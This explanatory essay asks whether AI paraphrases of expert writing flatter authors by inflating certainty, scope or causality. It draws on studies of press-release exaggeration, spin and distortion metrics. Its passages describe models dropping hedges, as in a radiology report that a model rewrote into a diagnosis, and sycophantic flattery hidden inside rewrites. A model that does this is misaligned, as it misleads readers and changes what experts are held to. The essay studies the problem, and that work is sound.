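# Do AI paraphrases of an expert's writing flatter the expert or preserve the meaning?

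## What it means for a paraphrase to be faithful, and for one to flatter

Scientists, doctors and analysts commonly ask large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to fix a paragraph's grammar or put it in plainer words, and they expect their claims to stay the same. Sometimes the rewrite makes a finding more certain or broader than it was in the original. This tends to make the author look better, which raises the suspicion that the model is flattering the person who asked. Testing that suspicion requires a clear idea of when two texts make the same claim.

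### A worked example

Suppose a sleep researcher writes this sentence about an invented study:

> Among 84 night-shift nurses at two hospitals, napping before work correlated with roughly 15 per cent fewer charting errors, so naps may be worth testing as a safety measure.

A language model could return a faithful rewrite:

> Among 84 night-shift nurses at two hospitals, napping before a shift was associated with about 15 per cent fewer charting errors. The result suggests that naps might be worth a trial as a safety measure.

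It could return an embellished one:

> Napping before a night shift cuts nurses' charting errors by 15 per cent, a striking new finding that establishes naps as an effective safety measure.

Or it could weaken the claim:

> Napping may have been linked to charting errors among a few nurses at two hospitals, but it is unclear whether this matters for safety.

| | Source | Faithful | Embellished | Weakened |
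|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | states the link outright; "suggests" and "may" for its use | same | "establishes" | the link itself "may have been" there |
| Scope | 84 night-shift nurses, two hospitals | same | night-shift nurses in general | "a few nurses"; night work gone |
| Causality | "correlated with" | "went along with" | "cuts" | "some link" (unchanged) |
| Precision | "roughly 15 per cent fewer" | "about 15 per cent fewer" | "by 15 per cent" | no figure, no direction |
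| Novelty and importance | "may be worth testing" | "might merit a trial" | "striking new finding", "effective" | importance "unclear" |

The embellished version keeps the source's topic and figure but has the researcher saying that naps cause the drop, that the drop holds for night-shift nurses everywhere, and that the matter is settled. Someone skimming the two would probably still say that they report the same finding. The change in the weakened version is easier to miss. The researcher states the correlation flatly and hedges only what might follow from it, while the weakened version hedges the correlation too.

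### Same topic, different commitments

A paraphrase says the same thing in other words, but scholars have never agreed on how strictly to take "the same". Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, contrasted the strict logical definition, which requires exact equivalence, with the looser one common in linguistics. They catalogued 25 operations that produce what they call quasi-paraphrases. These allow buses that "seat 40 students each" to become buses that "might accommodate" 40, "at least 23" soldiers to become "about 25", and even "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" to become "Google bought YouTube". Two annotators tested most of the operations on ten sentence pairs each. On average, they accepted 80 per cent of the pairs with a changed modal verb (a word like "may" or "must") and 95 per cent of those with an approximately equal number. By that standard, much of the embellished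 nap sentence would count as a paraphrase.

A decade later, Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, still found no accepted definition of paraphrase. They sorted 25 rewriting tasks by whether the result must keep the original's exact meaning or only a similar one, and they put copy editing, simplification and style adjustment in the strict group. Experts give these tasks to language models, so the strict standard is the fair one here. A faithful paraphrase commits the author to the same claims as the original, at the same strength and scope.

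A commitment is what a sentence binds its author to: how certain, general and precise the claim is, and whether it is causal. The word comes from the philosophy of language. According to the entry on assertion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Sanders Peirce held that a person who asserts something becomes liable to penalties if it turns out false. Robert Brandom focused on the conversation that follows, in which the speaker must defend the claim against legitimate challenges and the hearer may repeat whatever follows from it. "Probably" and "I think" lower the commitment, and "surely" raises it. Unlike the original sentence, the embellished rewrite gives a ward manager grounds to tell staff that naps cut errors and cite the researcher for it, and gives a sceptical colleague grounds to demand proof of causation.

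Words that limit a claim in this way, such as "may", "suggests" and "in this sample", are called hedges, and they are easy to mistake for padding. Hyland (2005) argued in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* that academics use them to state how much is actually known ("X may cause Y"), to protect their reputations if a claim later proves wrong, and to let readers judge for themselves. Hyland counted about 85 hedges per paper across 56 research articles from eight disciplines. A model that polishes a whole article could therefore change what its author is answerable for in dozens of places without altering any of the results.

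Checking facts will not catch such changes. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the certainty a text expresses from its factual accuracy, and calls the preservation of both content and certainty "epistemic faithfulness". If X does cause Y, then "X may cause Y" and "X causes Y" are both true, but they differ in how much the author claims to know. In one real case from the paper, a radiology report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone. The language model Qwen3 kept the observation in its paraphrase but attributed the space to the disease. A doctor relying on that paraphrase might start treating a condition that the radiologist had only raised as a possibility.

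Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, offers a practical test for this kind of drift, which is to look for a situation that the source allows and the rewrite rules out. A mineral inclusion with "roughly 1.5 percent" water might hold 1.49 percent, but "exactly 1.5 percent" rules that out. We can see that the claim has changed without measuring the mineral. In the nap example, the researcher's sentence leaves open the possibility that naps do nothing and the nurses who nap simply have easier lives at home, which the embellished sentence excludes.

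The test also catches weakening when applied in reverse. The source rules out a sample in which napping went with *more* errors, but the weakened version allows it by claiming only "some link". If *S* is the set of situations the source allows and *R* the set the rewrite allows, the rewrite strengthens the claim when *R* leaves out any situation in *S*, and weakens it when *R* includes any situation outside *S*. A paraphrase is faithful when the two sets are equal.

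A paraphrase can strengthen a claim in some ways and weaken it in others. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example. A paper had found a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and dieting and unhealthy weight control among adolescents. The public report changed fathers to parents and adolescents to kids, and said that such conversations "could" cause eating disorders. This made the claim broader and more causal, but less certain. Wührl and colleagues therefore label causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism separately, and they found changes in all four even among pairs selected because their content matched closely.

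Precision should be listed separately, because adding "exactly" can change the meaning of a sentence that is otherwise untouched. So should novelty and importance. They overlap with sensationalism, but even a sober phrase like "the first evidence that" raises an author's standing. The test of permitted situations helps little with importance, because "striking" rules out no state of the world. A reader has to judge, and readers do not always agree. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a study of academic claims reworded by models, annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims' meanings had changed.

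### What the author wrote and what the author meant

The comparison so far has been with the text, but a paraphrase can also be compared with what the author meant. Suppose the nap study was a randomised trial, and the researcher wrote "correlated with" out of habit or because English is her third language. A rewrite with "reduced" departs from her sentence but comes closer to what she meant. Making such changes is part of a copy editor's job. Gohsen and colleagues quote a 1975 definition in which the copy editor's task is to "remove any obstacles between the reader and what the author wants to convey", and the obstacles include ambiguity and misleading information.

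People may have a good reason for preferring a changed version of their writing, so their preference alone doesn't show that the version flatters them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions. An AI model then wrote its own paragraph from the writer's numerical rating, notes or full text, and the writers could edit the AI's paragraph. They preferred the AI version in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those they said this was because it reflected their opinion better than their own words had.

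That answer deserves some weight, but it isn't proof. People have a strong incentive to recognise a more articulate version of their writing as what they meant all along. A better guide to what an expert meant is a record made before the model paraphrased the text, such as an analysis plan or a note of how confident she was in the result.

A paraphrase of expert writing also has to be judged against the evidence. The nap researcher may privately believe that naps work. If a rewrite changes her sentence to match that belief, it conveys what she means, but her paper then claims more than a study of 84 nurses can support. Kaliutau, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice, makes the related point that a stronger claim needs more evidence even when it happens to be true. *Commitment and communication* (Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues, 2020) asks whether audiences hold speakers to what they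 say or to what they mean. Whatever the answer in conversation, readers of a journal article have little besides the words to go on.

Embellishment is best defined as a change that makes the work or its author look stronger than the original text does, because everyone can inspect the text. Some embellishments correct an author who was too modest, while others claim something nobody has shown, and a reader needs to know the study to tell which is which.

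### Praise beside the text and flattery inside it

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreeing with, praising or pleasing the user ahead of accuracy. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, covers only answers that match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. That definition fits a model that gives up a correct answer under pressure, but it fits rewriting badly because the user usually hasn't asked for an opinion. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that applies more widely. It calls a response sycophantic when the user has given some cue about a belief, a preference or a self-image, the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the response less grounded, cautious or independent. Under this rule, warmth alone is not sycophancy, and a sycophantic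 response need not contain a factual error.

A model can flatter an author in its comments on a draft or in the paraphrase itself. If it writes "What an impressive study!" above a faithful rewrite, the author can discount the praise, and readers of the paper won't see it. But a model that offers no praise can still flatter the author by changing "suggests" to "establishes". The author may not notice the change, and readers will see the stronger claim under the author's name. Researchers have paid much less attention to this hidden flattery. Of the 70 papers on sycophancy reviewed in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), one dealt with implicit affirmation of a user's competence or other traits.

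Rewording that flatters the speaker predates current worries about chatbots. Gohsen and colleagues list "positive reframing" among the recognised paraphrasing tasks, with an example in which a cook's "This was a bland dish" becomes "I've made dishes that are much tastier than this one." Flattery is the purpose of that task, but an expert who asks for a grammar check hasn't asked to be flattered.

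### Four questions

The claim that AI paraphrases flatter experts runs together several claims that need different evidence:

1. Does the rewrite change the meaning, that is, the author's commitments?
2. Does the change favour the author?
3. Do authors or readers prefer the rewrite for that reason?
4. Does the model do it more when the author is the one asking?

A change of meaning can leave the author worse off, as the weakened nap sentence does. Models also blunt arguments in practice. In the user study in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy use of a model led to a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. Someone with a case to argue gains little from that. Even a strengthened claim helps its author only with some audiences. If hedges protect reputations, as Hyland holds, removing them may impress a journalist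 but expose the author to criticism from a specialist referee who knows how small the sample was.

A favourable change also does not explain why people choose a text. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI rated the same writers 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when they read the AI-assisted versions. The writers preferred those versions too, but they may have chosen them for being clearer and far more informative, as readers also judged them to be. Similarly, someone might choose the embellished version in the nap example because it is six words shorter than the source. To show that people want the embellishment itself, an experimenter would have to offer them two equally polished rewrites, one faithful and one inflated, without saying which was which.

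Even if people prefer the inflated version, the model may not be treating the user's writing differently from anyone else's. Qwen3 dropped the radiologist's hedge from a report that Belem and colleagues had taken from a research archive, so the radiologist was not the user. Dropping everyone's hedges misleads readers just as badly, but it isn't sycophancy as Li and colleagues define it, because it doesn't depend on a cue from the user. To distinguish this habit from sycophancy, researchers can submit the same sentence twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the paraphrases. If both are equally inflated, an expert gains nothing by hiding that the draft is hers.

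## How people distort science when they retell it

People exaggerated scientific findings long before language models did. A model that changes "is associated with" to "causes" may have learned this from human writing, and its error rate is hard to interpret until we know how often people make the same change. The closest human equivalent of an AI paraphrase is probably the university press release. A press officer, who is rarely a specialist in the subject, rewrites an expert's paper in plainer words, and the expert usually checks the draft before release.

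### From the paper to the news

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues studied 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the journal article behind it, and with any of 668 news stories that followed from it. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice more direct than the paper's, causal claims drawn from correlational results, and claims about humans drawn from work on animals, cells or simulations.

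They rated causal claims on a seven-level scale, from no claim at all, through "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates", "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase", up to "drinking wine increases cancer risk". They counted a release as exaggerated if its main claim ranked higher on the scale than anything in the paper's abstract or discussion. *Happy hyperbole* (McCredie, 2014) gives a typical example. Researchers had found "significant associations" between antidepressants and severe adverse outcomes in people over 65 with depression. The university's headline was "New antidepressants increase risks for elderly". This turns an association into an effect and omits the patients' depression, which might itself explain some of the bad outcomes.

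Sumner and colleagues found that, where each kind of exaggeration was possible, 40 per cent of university press releases exaggerated the advice, 33 per cent the causal claim and 36 per cent the relevance to humans. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81 per cent of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when the release kept to the paper. The figures were 86 and 10 per cent for claims about humans, and 58 and 17 per cent for advice. Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but most of the exaggeration in the news stories was already in the press releases.

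The same group repeated the exercise twice. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, examined 534 releases from journals such as the *Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Nature*. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, returned to the same 20 universities for a sample of 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. The results for causal claims hardly moved:

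| Source of the releases | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated, after a faithful release | Exaggerated releases that got coverage | Faithful releases that got coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% | 57% | 50% |
| Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% | 66% | 49% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% | 57% | 56% |

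The result for advice did not replicate in the later university sample, where 49 per cent of news stories exaggerated advice after an exaggerated release, compared with 60 per cent after a faithful one. Chance could explain the difference. Bratton and colleagues suspect a problem with the measure. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a press officer adds a warning not to eat too much of it, the warning counts as exaggerated advice under the coding scheme.

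These studies are observational, so they don't strictly show that exaggeration in press releases causes exaggeration in the news. A researcher who oversells a finding to the press office will probably oversell it to reporters too. Matt Shipman, a university press officer whom Hughes (2014) interviewed for *The Power of a Press Release*, made this objection and suggested that the release may be a symptom of the problem. Journalists do read and copy press releases, so releases very likely cause some of the exaggeration, but we can't tell from these studies how much.

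### How much of this is really exaggeration

The figure of one in three depends on treating every step of the scale as a difference in meaning. The Cardiff group later tested readers and found that they did not consistently rank "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with" in any order, though they did see "can cause" and "causes" as stronger than all three. Petroc Sumner said in the European Science-Media Hub's interview *A scientist's opinion* (2022) that choosing between "might cut" and "is correlated with cutting" makes "no difference to readers". With the scale merged to match what readers notice, the rate of causal overstatement in the 2011 university releases was 19 per cent.

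"May cause" and "is correlated with" are different claims because they are true in different situations. A specialist referee might object if one were swapped for the other, though a member of the public might see no change. Researchers judging AI paraphrases will therefore report a higher rate of distortion if they count every such swap than if they count only the jump to "causes", even when they examine the same texts.

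The Cardiff studies also erred in the other direction, because they took the paper as the baseline and so counted a release as faithful even when it repeated an unjustified claim from the paper. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), Bratton, Adams and colleagues looked at 168 papers based on correlational evidence and estimated that 40 per cent already contained causal claims.

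An exaggeration is also not proof that somebody meant to mislead. Sumner and colleagues say they have no evidence that the small changes they counted were conscious hype, and they suggest that some came from trying to write shorter, more direct sentences, since "boosts" is shorter than "is related to an increase in". Researchers and press officers also told the group that they sometimes left animals out of a release, which made the findings seem to apply to humans, partly to avoid drawing protesters' attention to their animal laboratories. From 2014 most of the universities signed a national agreement to be open about animal research, and the rate of such exaggeration fell from 36 per cent in 2011 to 21 per cent in the 2014–15 sample.

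### Whether careful wording costs coverage

None of the three samples showed a statistically significant gain in news coverage from exaggerated causal claims. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the usual excuse for exaggeration, that cautious science doesn't make the news, because the raw difference favoured exaggeration each time. In the journal sample, the confidence interval ran from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 35. A Dutch study of 129 university press releases, which Bratton and colleagues describe as the most direct independent replication, found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

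The comparison may also underestimate how much exaggeration increases coverage. Sumner pointed out in Science News' *This study of hype in press releases will change journalism* that an intrinsically newsworthy finding doesn't need exaggerating. If press officers save exaggeration for dull papers, it could be increasing their coverage even though releases with and without it get equal coverage.

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that avoids this problem. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 health-related releases shortly before issuing them, and the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, so that correlational studies got "may" or "is associated with" and experiments kept direct causal language. For the second, they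 suggested an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and a control group got an irrelevant synonym swap, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could refuse the changes.

Coverage was 55 per cent both with and without the suggested claims. It was 53 per cent with the explicit statements and 56 per cent without them, which was not a significant difference. News headlines matched the evidence slightly more often when the researchers had suggested claims (56 per cent, compared with 52 per cent), but the difference for the stories' main claims was not significant.

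The trial barely changed what journalists received. Many press officers were already writing cautiously, and some of the others declined the suggestions. Among releases on observational studies, 91 per cent of main claims were suitably cautious with the intervention and 82 per cent without it. That small difference makes the trial a weak test of whether wording matters. The confidence interval for coverage is also consistent with a fall from 55 per cent to about 46, which a press office would notice.

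Adams and colleagues therefore also compared the releases by their final content, which loses the benefit of randomisation. News headlines matched the evidence 60 per cent of the time when the release's headline did, and 32 per cent when it didn't. A statement about causation appeared in 20 per cent of stories when the release included one and in under 1 per cent otherwise. Releases with such a statement were covered more often (66 per cent against 52), though more careful press offices may have had better stories.

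The cleanest evidence comes from a smaller experiment that Bratton and colleagues summarise. Trainee journalists judged the newsworthiness of press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and whether they included a caveat. Neither made a detectable difference to which stories they picked. The reasons they gave were mostly the appeal of the topic and the size of the audience. Editors on deadline may choose differently, but together with the trial, this result makes it unlikely that scientists lose much attention by wording their claims carefully.

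Adams and colleagues report that parallel research found caveats led readers to rate the researchers as less confident, but didn't make the story less interesting. Anyone who wants to look sure of their results may therefore have a reason to cut caveats, even if the coverage would be the same either way.

Press offices can change their habits. Bratton and colleagues examined press releases on correlational papers that had not themselves overclaimed. They found causal overstatement in 28 per cent of the releases from early 2014 and 13 per cent of those from early 2015, just after the first Cardiff paper came out. When the European Science-Media Hub asked Sumner whether the paper had caused the drop or was correlated with it, he said it was correlated.

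### Spin in the abstracts that scientists write

Distortion can begin in a paper's abstract, which the researchers write themselves. Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that is "more optimistic than the results justify", whether or not anyone intended it, as Velde, van Heteren and colleagues (2021) put it in *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials*. The standard case is a clinical trial that finds no statistically significant effect on its primary outcome, the measure it was set up to test. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues classified the ways authors spin such a result, and *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* reproduces their classification. Some authors stress a secondary outcome that did reach significance, or a subgroup of patients who seemed to benefit. Some treat the lack of a difference as proof that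 two treatments work equally well, and others recommend the treatment despite the result.

Spin of this kind is common. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* reports spin in 57 per cent of the abstracts for 93 heart trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes. More recently, *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) reports it in 35 of 66 abstracts from allergy and immunology.

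Those samples contain only trials with disappointing results, so they can't show whether a disappointing result makes spin more likely. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* reviewed successful trials as well. It found spin in 14 of 22 trials with a nonsignificant primary result and in 9 of 46 with a significant one. The gap remained after adjustment for the trial's phase, its funding and the journal's standing. A failed trial offers more opportunities for spin, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, the gap is better evidence of a self-serving pattern than anything in the press release studies, because spin was more common when authors most needed it.

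Boutron's group also tested whether spin influences expert readers, in a randomised trial that the systematic review *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* summarises. Clinical researchers in oncology read trial abstracts with or without spin. Those who read the spun versions rated the treatment as more beneficial, by an average of 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and were more interested in reading the full paper. But they also rated the trial as less rigorous, so spin that flatters a finding doesn't necessarily flatter the scientists behind it.

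Spin in a paper's abstract also carries over into press releases. Scientific American's *Scientists play a large role in bad medical reporting* reports that, in an analysis of press releases about clinical trials, 93 per cent of those with spin came from papers with spin in the abstract. No other factor the researchers examined was significantly associated with spin in the release.

### Promotional words before chatbots

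Scientists were also praising their own work more. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, searched 901,717 abstracts of successful funding applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They found that 130 adjective forms they classed as hype became more frequent between 1985 and 2020. Halvorson, Wong and Feeley (2024), in *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, applied a similar list of 139 adjectives to 112,916 journal abstracts. The share of abstracts containing at least one of these adjectives rose from 67 per cent in 1985 to 92.5 per cent in 2020, and the average number per abstract rose from 1.1 to 2.6. Both increases came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

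Counting adjectives is a crude way to measure hype, because some research really is novel and longer abstracts have room for more adjectives of every kind. Forty of the words on the orthopaedic list became rarer. The NIH sample includes only successful applications, so it can't show whether hype helped them succeed. But the counts detect claims of novelty and importance, which the causal scale misses.

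Researchers may copy some of this promotional wording into papers from their grant applications. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* cites an estimate that biomedical researchers spend 20 to 34 days drafting and editing each application, and suggests that they later reuse the wording when they write up the results. An expert who pastes such an abstract into a chatbot has already embellished the work. A faithful paraphrase would keep the embellishment, so comparing it with the abstract would not reveal the problem.

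### What scientists approve

Universities rarely issue a press release without the scientist's approval, and Sumner and colleagues conclude that most of the responsibility for exaggeration must lie with the scientific authors. Shipman told Hughes that he sends each draft back to the researcher and asks them to check the emphasis, context and tone as well as the facts, though Hughes notes that other press officers are less thorough. If a release still exaggerates after the researcher has checked it, the person best placed to catch the exaggeration has missed it or let it stand.

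Many scientists recognise that press releases exaggerate their work. McCredie reports an online survey by the Cardiff group in which 40 per cent of scientists who had had a press release about their work said that the most recent one was exaggerated. The share was lower among scientists who were more involved, but it stayed above 30 per cent even among those who had written the release themselves. The same scientists overwhelmingly blamed the media for exaggerated science news, which led the researchers to write that "as a group we appear to engage in doublethink".

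The group published this preliminary survey as a supplement to the main study, and people who answer questions about hype may not be typical. The survey also doesn't show that scientists prefer the exaggerated version, since nobody offered them a faithful one. A scientist might accept "boosts" because the press officer seemed to know what journalists want, or because arguing over one verb felt petty. The answers do show that many experts can recognise an overstatement of their own work and still let it go out, so an author's approval of an AI paraphrase is poor evidence that it is faithful.

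The journal releases also give no support to the idea that authors restrain exaggeration. Authors usually have less input into these than into university releases, so if authors restrained exaggeration, journal releases should contain more of it. They contained less, at 21 per cent for causal claims against 33 per cent in university releases. This doesn't prove that authors add to the hype, because Sumner and colleagues suggest another explanation, that universities compete harder for attention than a few elite journals do.

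Quoting an outside expert may be a better check on exaggeration. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) pooled the British press releases from 2011 with the Dutch ones. Nearly all the British releases contained a quotation, most often from one of the study's own authors. Only about 7 per cent of news stories in either country added a quotation from an outside expert. The odds of an exaggerated causal claim were 2.6 times as high in stories without one. The outside quotation may not explain the whole difference, because reporters who have time to call a second scientist probably also have time to read the paper.

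## How changes of meaning are measured, and how well

Sumner and colleagues compared press releases with papers by hand. Researchers who test language models have thousands of rewrites to compare, so most use a program, and the distortion rates they publish depend on what the program can detect.

The job is hard because one small word can matter more than ten large ones. Take a shortened version of the nap sentence, "Napping before a shift may reduce charting errors", and two rewrites of it:

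- a distorted one that drops the hedge: "Napping before a shift reduces charting errors."
- a faithful one that changes most of the words: "Taking a nap before work might lower the number of charting errors."

A good metric should give the faithful rewrite the better score.

### Counting words and comparing embeddings

The oldest metrics, such as ROUGE and BLEU, count the words or short phrases that two texts share. A common score is twice the number of matching words divided by the total number of words in both texts. The source has eight words and the distorted rewrite has seven, and six of them match exactly, so the distorted rewrite scores 2 × 6 / (8 + 7) = 0.80. The faithful rewrite has twelve words, of which only "a", "before", "charting" and "errors" match, so it scores half as much, 2 × 4 / (8 + 12) = 0.40. Ignoring word endings, so that "reduce" matches "reduces" and "napping" matches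 "nap", raises the scores to 0.93 and 0.50, but the distorted rewrite still scores much higher.

Embedding models account for synonyms by turning each text into a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match. "Lower" and "reduce" count as close, but so do "may reduce" and "reduces", because they have the same topic.

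Belem and colleagues incidentally tested whether cosine similarity detects changes in certainty while they were building a better measure. They had two language models edit scientific findings to change only how certain the wording was, raising the certainty in one set and lowering it in another. The median cosine similarity between the originals and the edited versions was close to 1 in both sets. The researchers reasonably took this as a sign that the edits had left the rest of the content unchanged. It also means that the score can't show whether a paraphrase kept a hedge.

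The same problem occurs in longer documents. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three language models summarise clinical documents or rewrite them for patients, with and without instructions to preserve uncertainty. They scored the results with BERTScore, which matches each word in one text to the word with the most similar embedding in the other. The average score stayed between 82 and 86 per cent in all twelve conditions. But among the clinical claims that remained in the output, the share that kept their original level of certainty ranged from 34 to 63 per cent.

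BERTScore was lowest in the three conditions where the models preserved the least certainty information, though those rewrites may simply have departed further from their sources in every way. But the score varied by only about 4 points, while the preservation of certainty information varied by 29. Someone who saw only a score of 82 per cent could not tell that most of the surviving claims no longer had their original level of certainty.

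### Entailment and question answering

Entailment models are better suited to measuring changes of meaning because they predict whether one text follows from another. This automates the earlier test of which situations a text allows. If a paraphrase changes "napping may reduce errors" to "napping reduces errors", it rules out naps that do nothing, which the original allowed. The original therefore doesn't entail the paraphrase, and the metric should flag the change.

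A check on a paraphrase has to test both whether the source entails the paraphrase and whether the paraphrase entails the source. Metrics for summaries generally test only the first, since a summary can leave things out. Such a metric will catch a strengthened claim but pass a weakened one, because "napping reduces errors" entails "napping may reduce errors".

Question-answering metrics generate questions from one text and compare the answers found in each text. Such a metric might generate "What does napping before a shift reduce?" from the distorted rewrite. The answer in both texts is "charting errors", so the rewrite passes. Only a question about certainty, such as "Is it established that napping reduces errors?", would detect the change.

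The trained models do not always behave as described above. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested metrics on AI summaries that contained errors and on versions that people had minimally corrected, which should score higher. They also had GPT-4 reword the summaries without changing the facts, which should leave the scores roughly the same. Scores from QuestEval, a question-answering metric, did not meaningfully improve after the corrections. Scores from several other metrics, including the entailment metric SummaC, changed too much after harmless rewording, and some changed more after the rewording than after the corrections. The researchers could also raise many of the scores by adding phrases with no content.

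Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, ran a similar test on summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers. They applied seven kinds of edit meant to preserve the meaning, such as paraphrase, simplification and synonym replacement, and checked whether the scores from six metrics stayed steady. No metric was fully steady. UniEval, a model trained to grade text, scored unreliably in all three collections when statements were reworded as logically equivalent negations. MiniCheck's scores barely changed for most edits, but these negations affected them too, especially in the legal texts.

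The scores also depended on the set-up, so a raw score means little unless we know exactly how it was calculated. For long documents, Mujahid and colleagues had each metric compare a summary sentence with the most similar sentences in the source. When they included two neighbouring sentences on either side, the average score from the AlignScore metric for the same legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64.

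That method keeps the highest score from any matching passage, so it could miss changes of meaning, particularly in scientific papers. A researcher describing earlier work in the introduction might write that naps reduce errors, then write in the discussion that naps may have reduced errors in the new study. If a rewrite drops the "may" from the discussion's claim, the method could still count the claim as supported because it matches the introduction.

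Mujahid and colleagues were looking for false alarms, so their test can't show how often the metrics miss a real change. It also depends on GPT-4o having preserved the meaning in its edits, which the researchers checked with an entailment model but not with human readers. If GPT-4o dropped some hedges while simplifying, a lower score would be correct, but the researchers would have counted it as a false alarm.

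### Checking claim by claim

A score for a whole text barely changes when one hedge is lost among hundreds of unchanged words. Du and colleagues avoid this by pairing each clinical claim in a document with its cue, the words that show how certain the claim is. In "possible pneumonia", the claim is "pneumonia" and the cue is "possible". They sort cues into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and merely something to check for. After a model rewrites the document, a program looks for each claim in the new version and compares its level of certainty with the original.

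This method classifies the nap sentence and both rewrites correctly. In the original, "may" marks the reduction in errors as possible. The faithful rewrite uses "might", which belongs to the same level. The distorted rewrite has no cue, so it counts as a definite assertion.

This method has many parts that can go wrong. Du and colleagues extracted 9,184 pairs from 1,200 documents using rules and word lists rather than a language model, so that they wouldn't be testing models with a model. Two of the researchers checked 891 of the pairs and judged 82 per cent of them correct, with moderate agreement. The program also has to find each claim again after the rewrite, and it found between 33 and 68 per cent of them, depending on the condition. Some of the missing claims were absent from the rewrite, but others may have been there in plain words that the program didn't recognise. The certainty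 measure excludes both kinds.

More than a third of the pairs are flat denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", which contain little or no uncertainty. The main measure of retained uncertainty therefore covers these denials as well as hedges.

### Asking another language model

An LLM judge is a language model that compares or scores texts in place of a human rater. LLM judging was the most robust of the methods that Ramprasad and Wallace tested. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, consistently rated corrected summaries higher than uncorrected ones, and harmless rewording had little effect on its ratings.

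The judge had one weakness that matters for expert writing. The researchers gave it source texts with altered facts, so that a summary could be true but unsupported by the source. The judge scored the true but unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1 per cent of cases, compared with 0.2 per cent when the source agreed with common knowledge. The rate is low, but experts often write about findings that are new or that contradict what people believed. If a judge has picked up from other texts the claim that naps reduce errors, it might not flag a rewrite that turns a cautious result into that claim.

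Researchers have not settled on a name for the error they want such judges to find. Nnamdi, Wang and colleagues (2026) call it *Epistemic Erosion* in the title of a paper that classes it as an error "beyond hallucination". Hallucination usually means content that a model makes up. Kaliutau cites that paper for evidence that models shift certainty in clinical, legal and scientific text. Belem and colleagues call the error certainty distortion and give a formula for it.

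Let *c* be the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1. The change in a rewrite is then

δ = *c*(rewrite) − *c*(source).

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the source, and a negative δ means it sounds less certain. Certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero, and it can be split into the share that shifted up and the share that shifted down. For example, if a model rewrites 100 sentences and makes 25 more certain and 15 less certain, its distortion rate is 40 per cent, and it inflates certainty 1.7 times as often as it reduces it. A model with 20 shifts each way would have the same distortion rate but would inflate and reduce certainty equally often.

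No one can observe *c* directly in a text, and Belem and colleagues found that models struggle to estimate it for one text at a time. A classifier from earlier research scored a sentence at 0.997 when its findings "suggested the importance of" a liver problem and at 0.999 when they "strongly support" it. Both scores were near the top of the classifier's scale, which left little room to separate the two versions. When the researchers asked a small language model for a number between 0 and 1, it often gave both versions of a sentence the same number.

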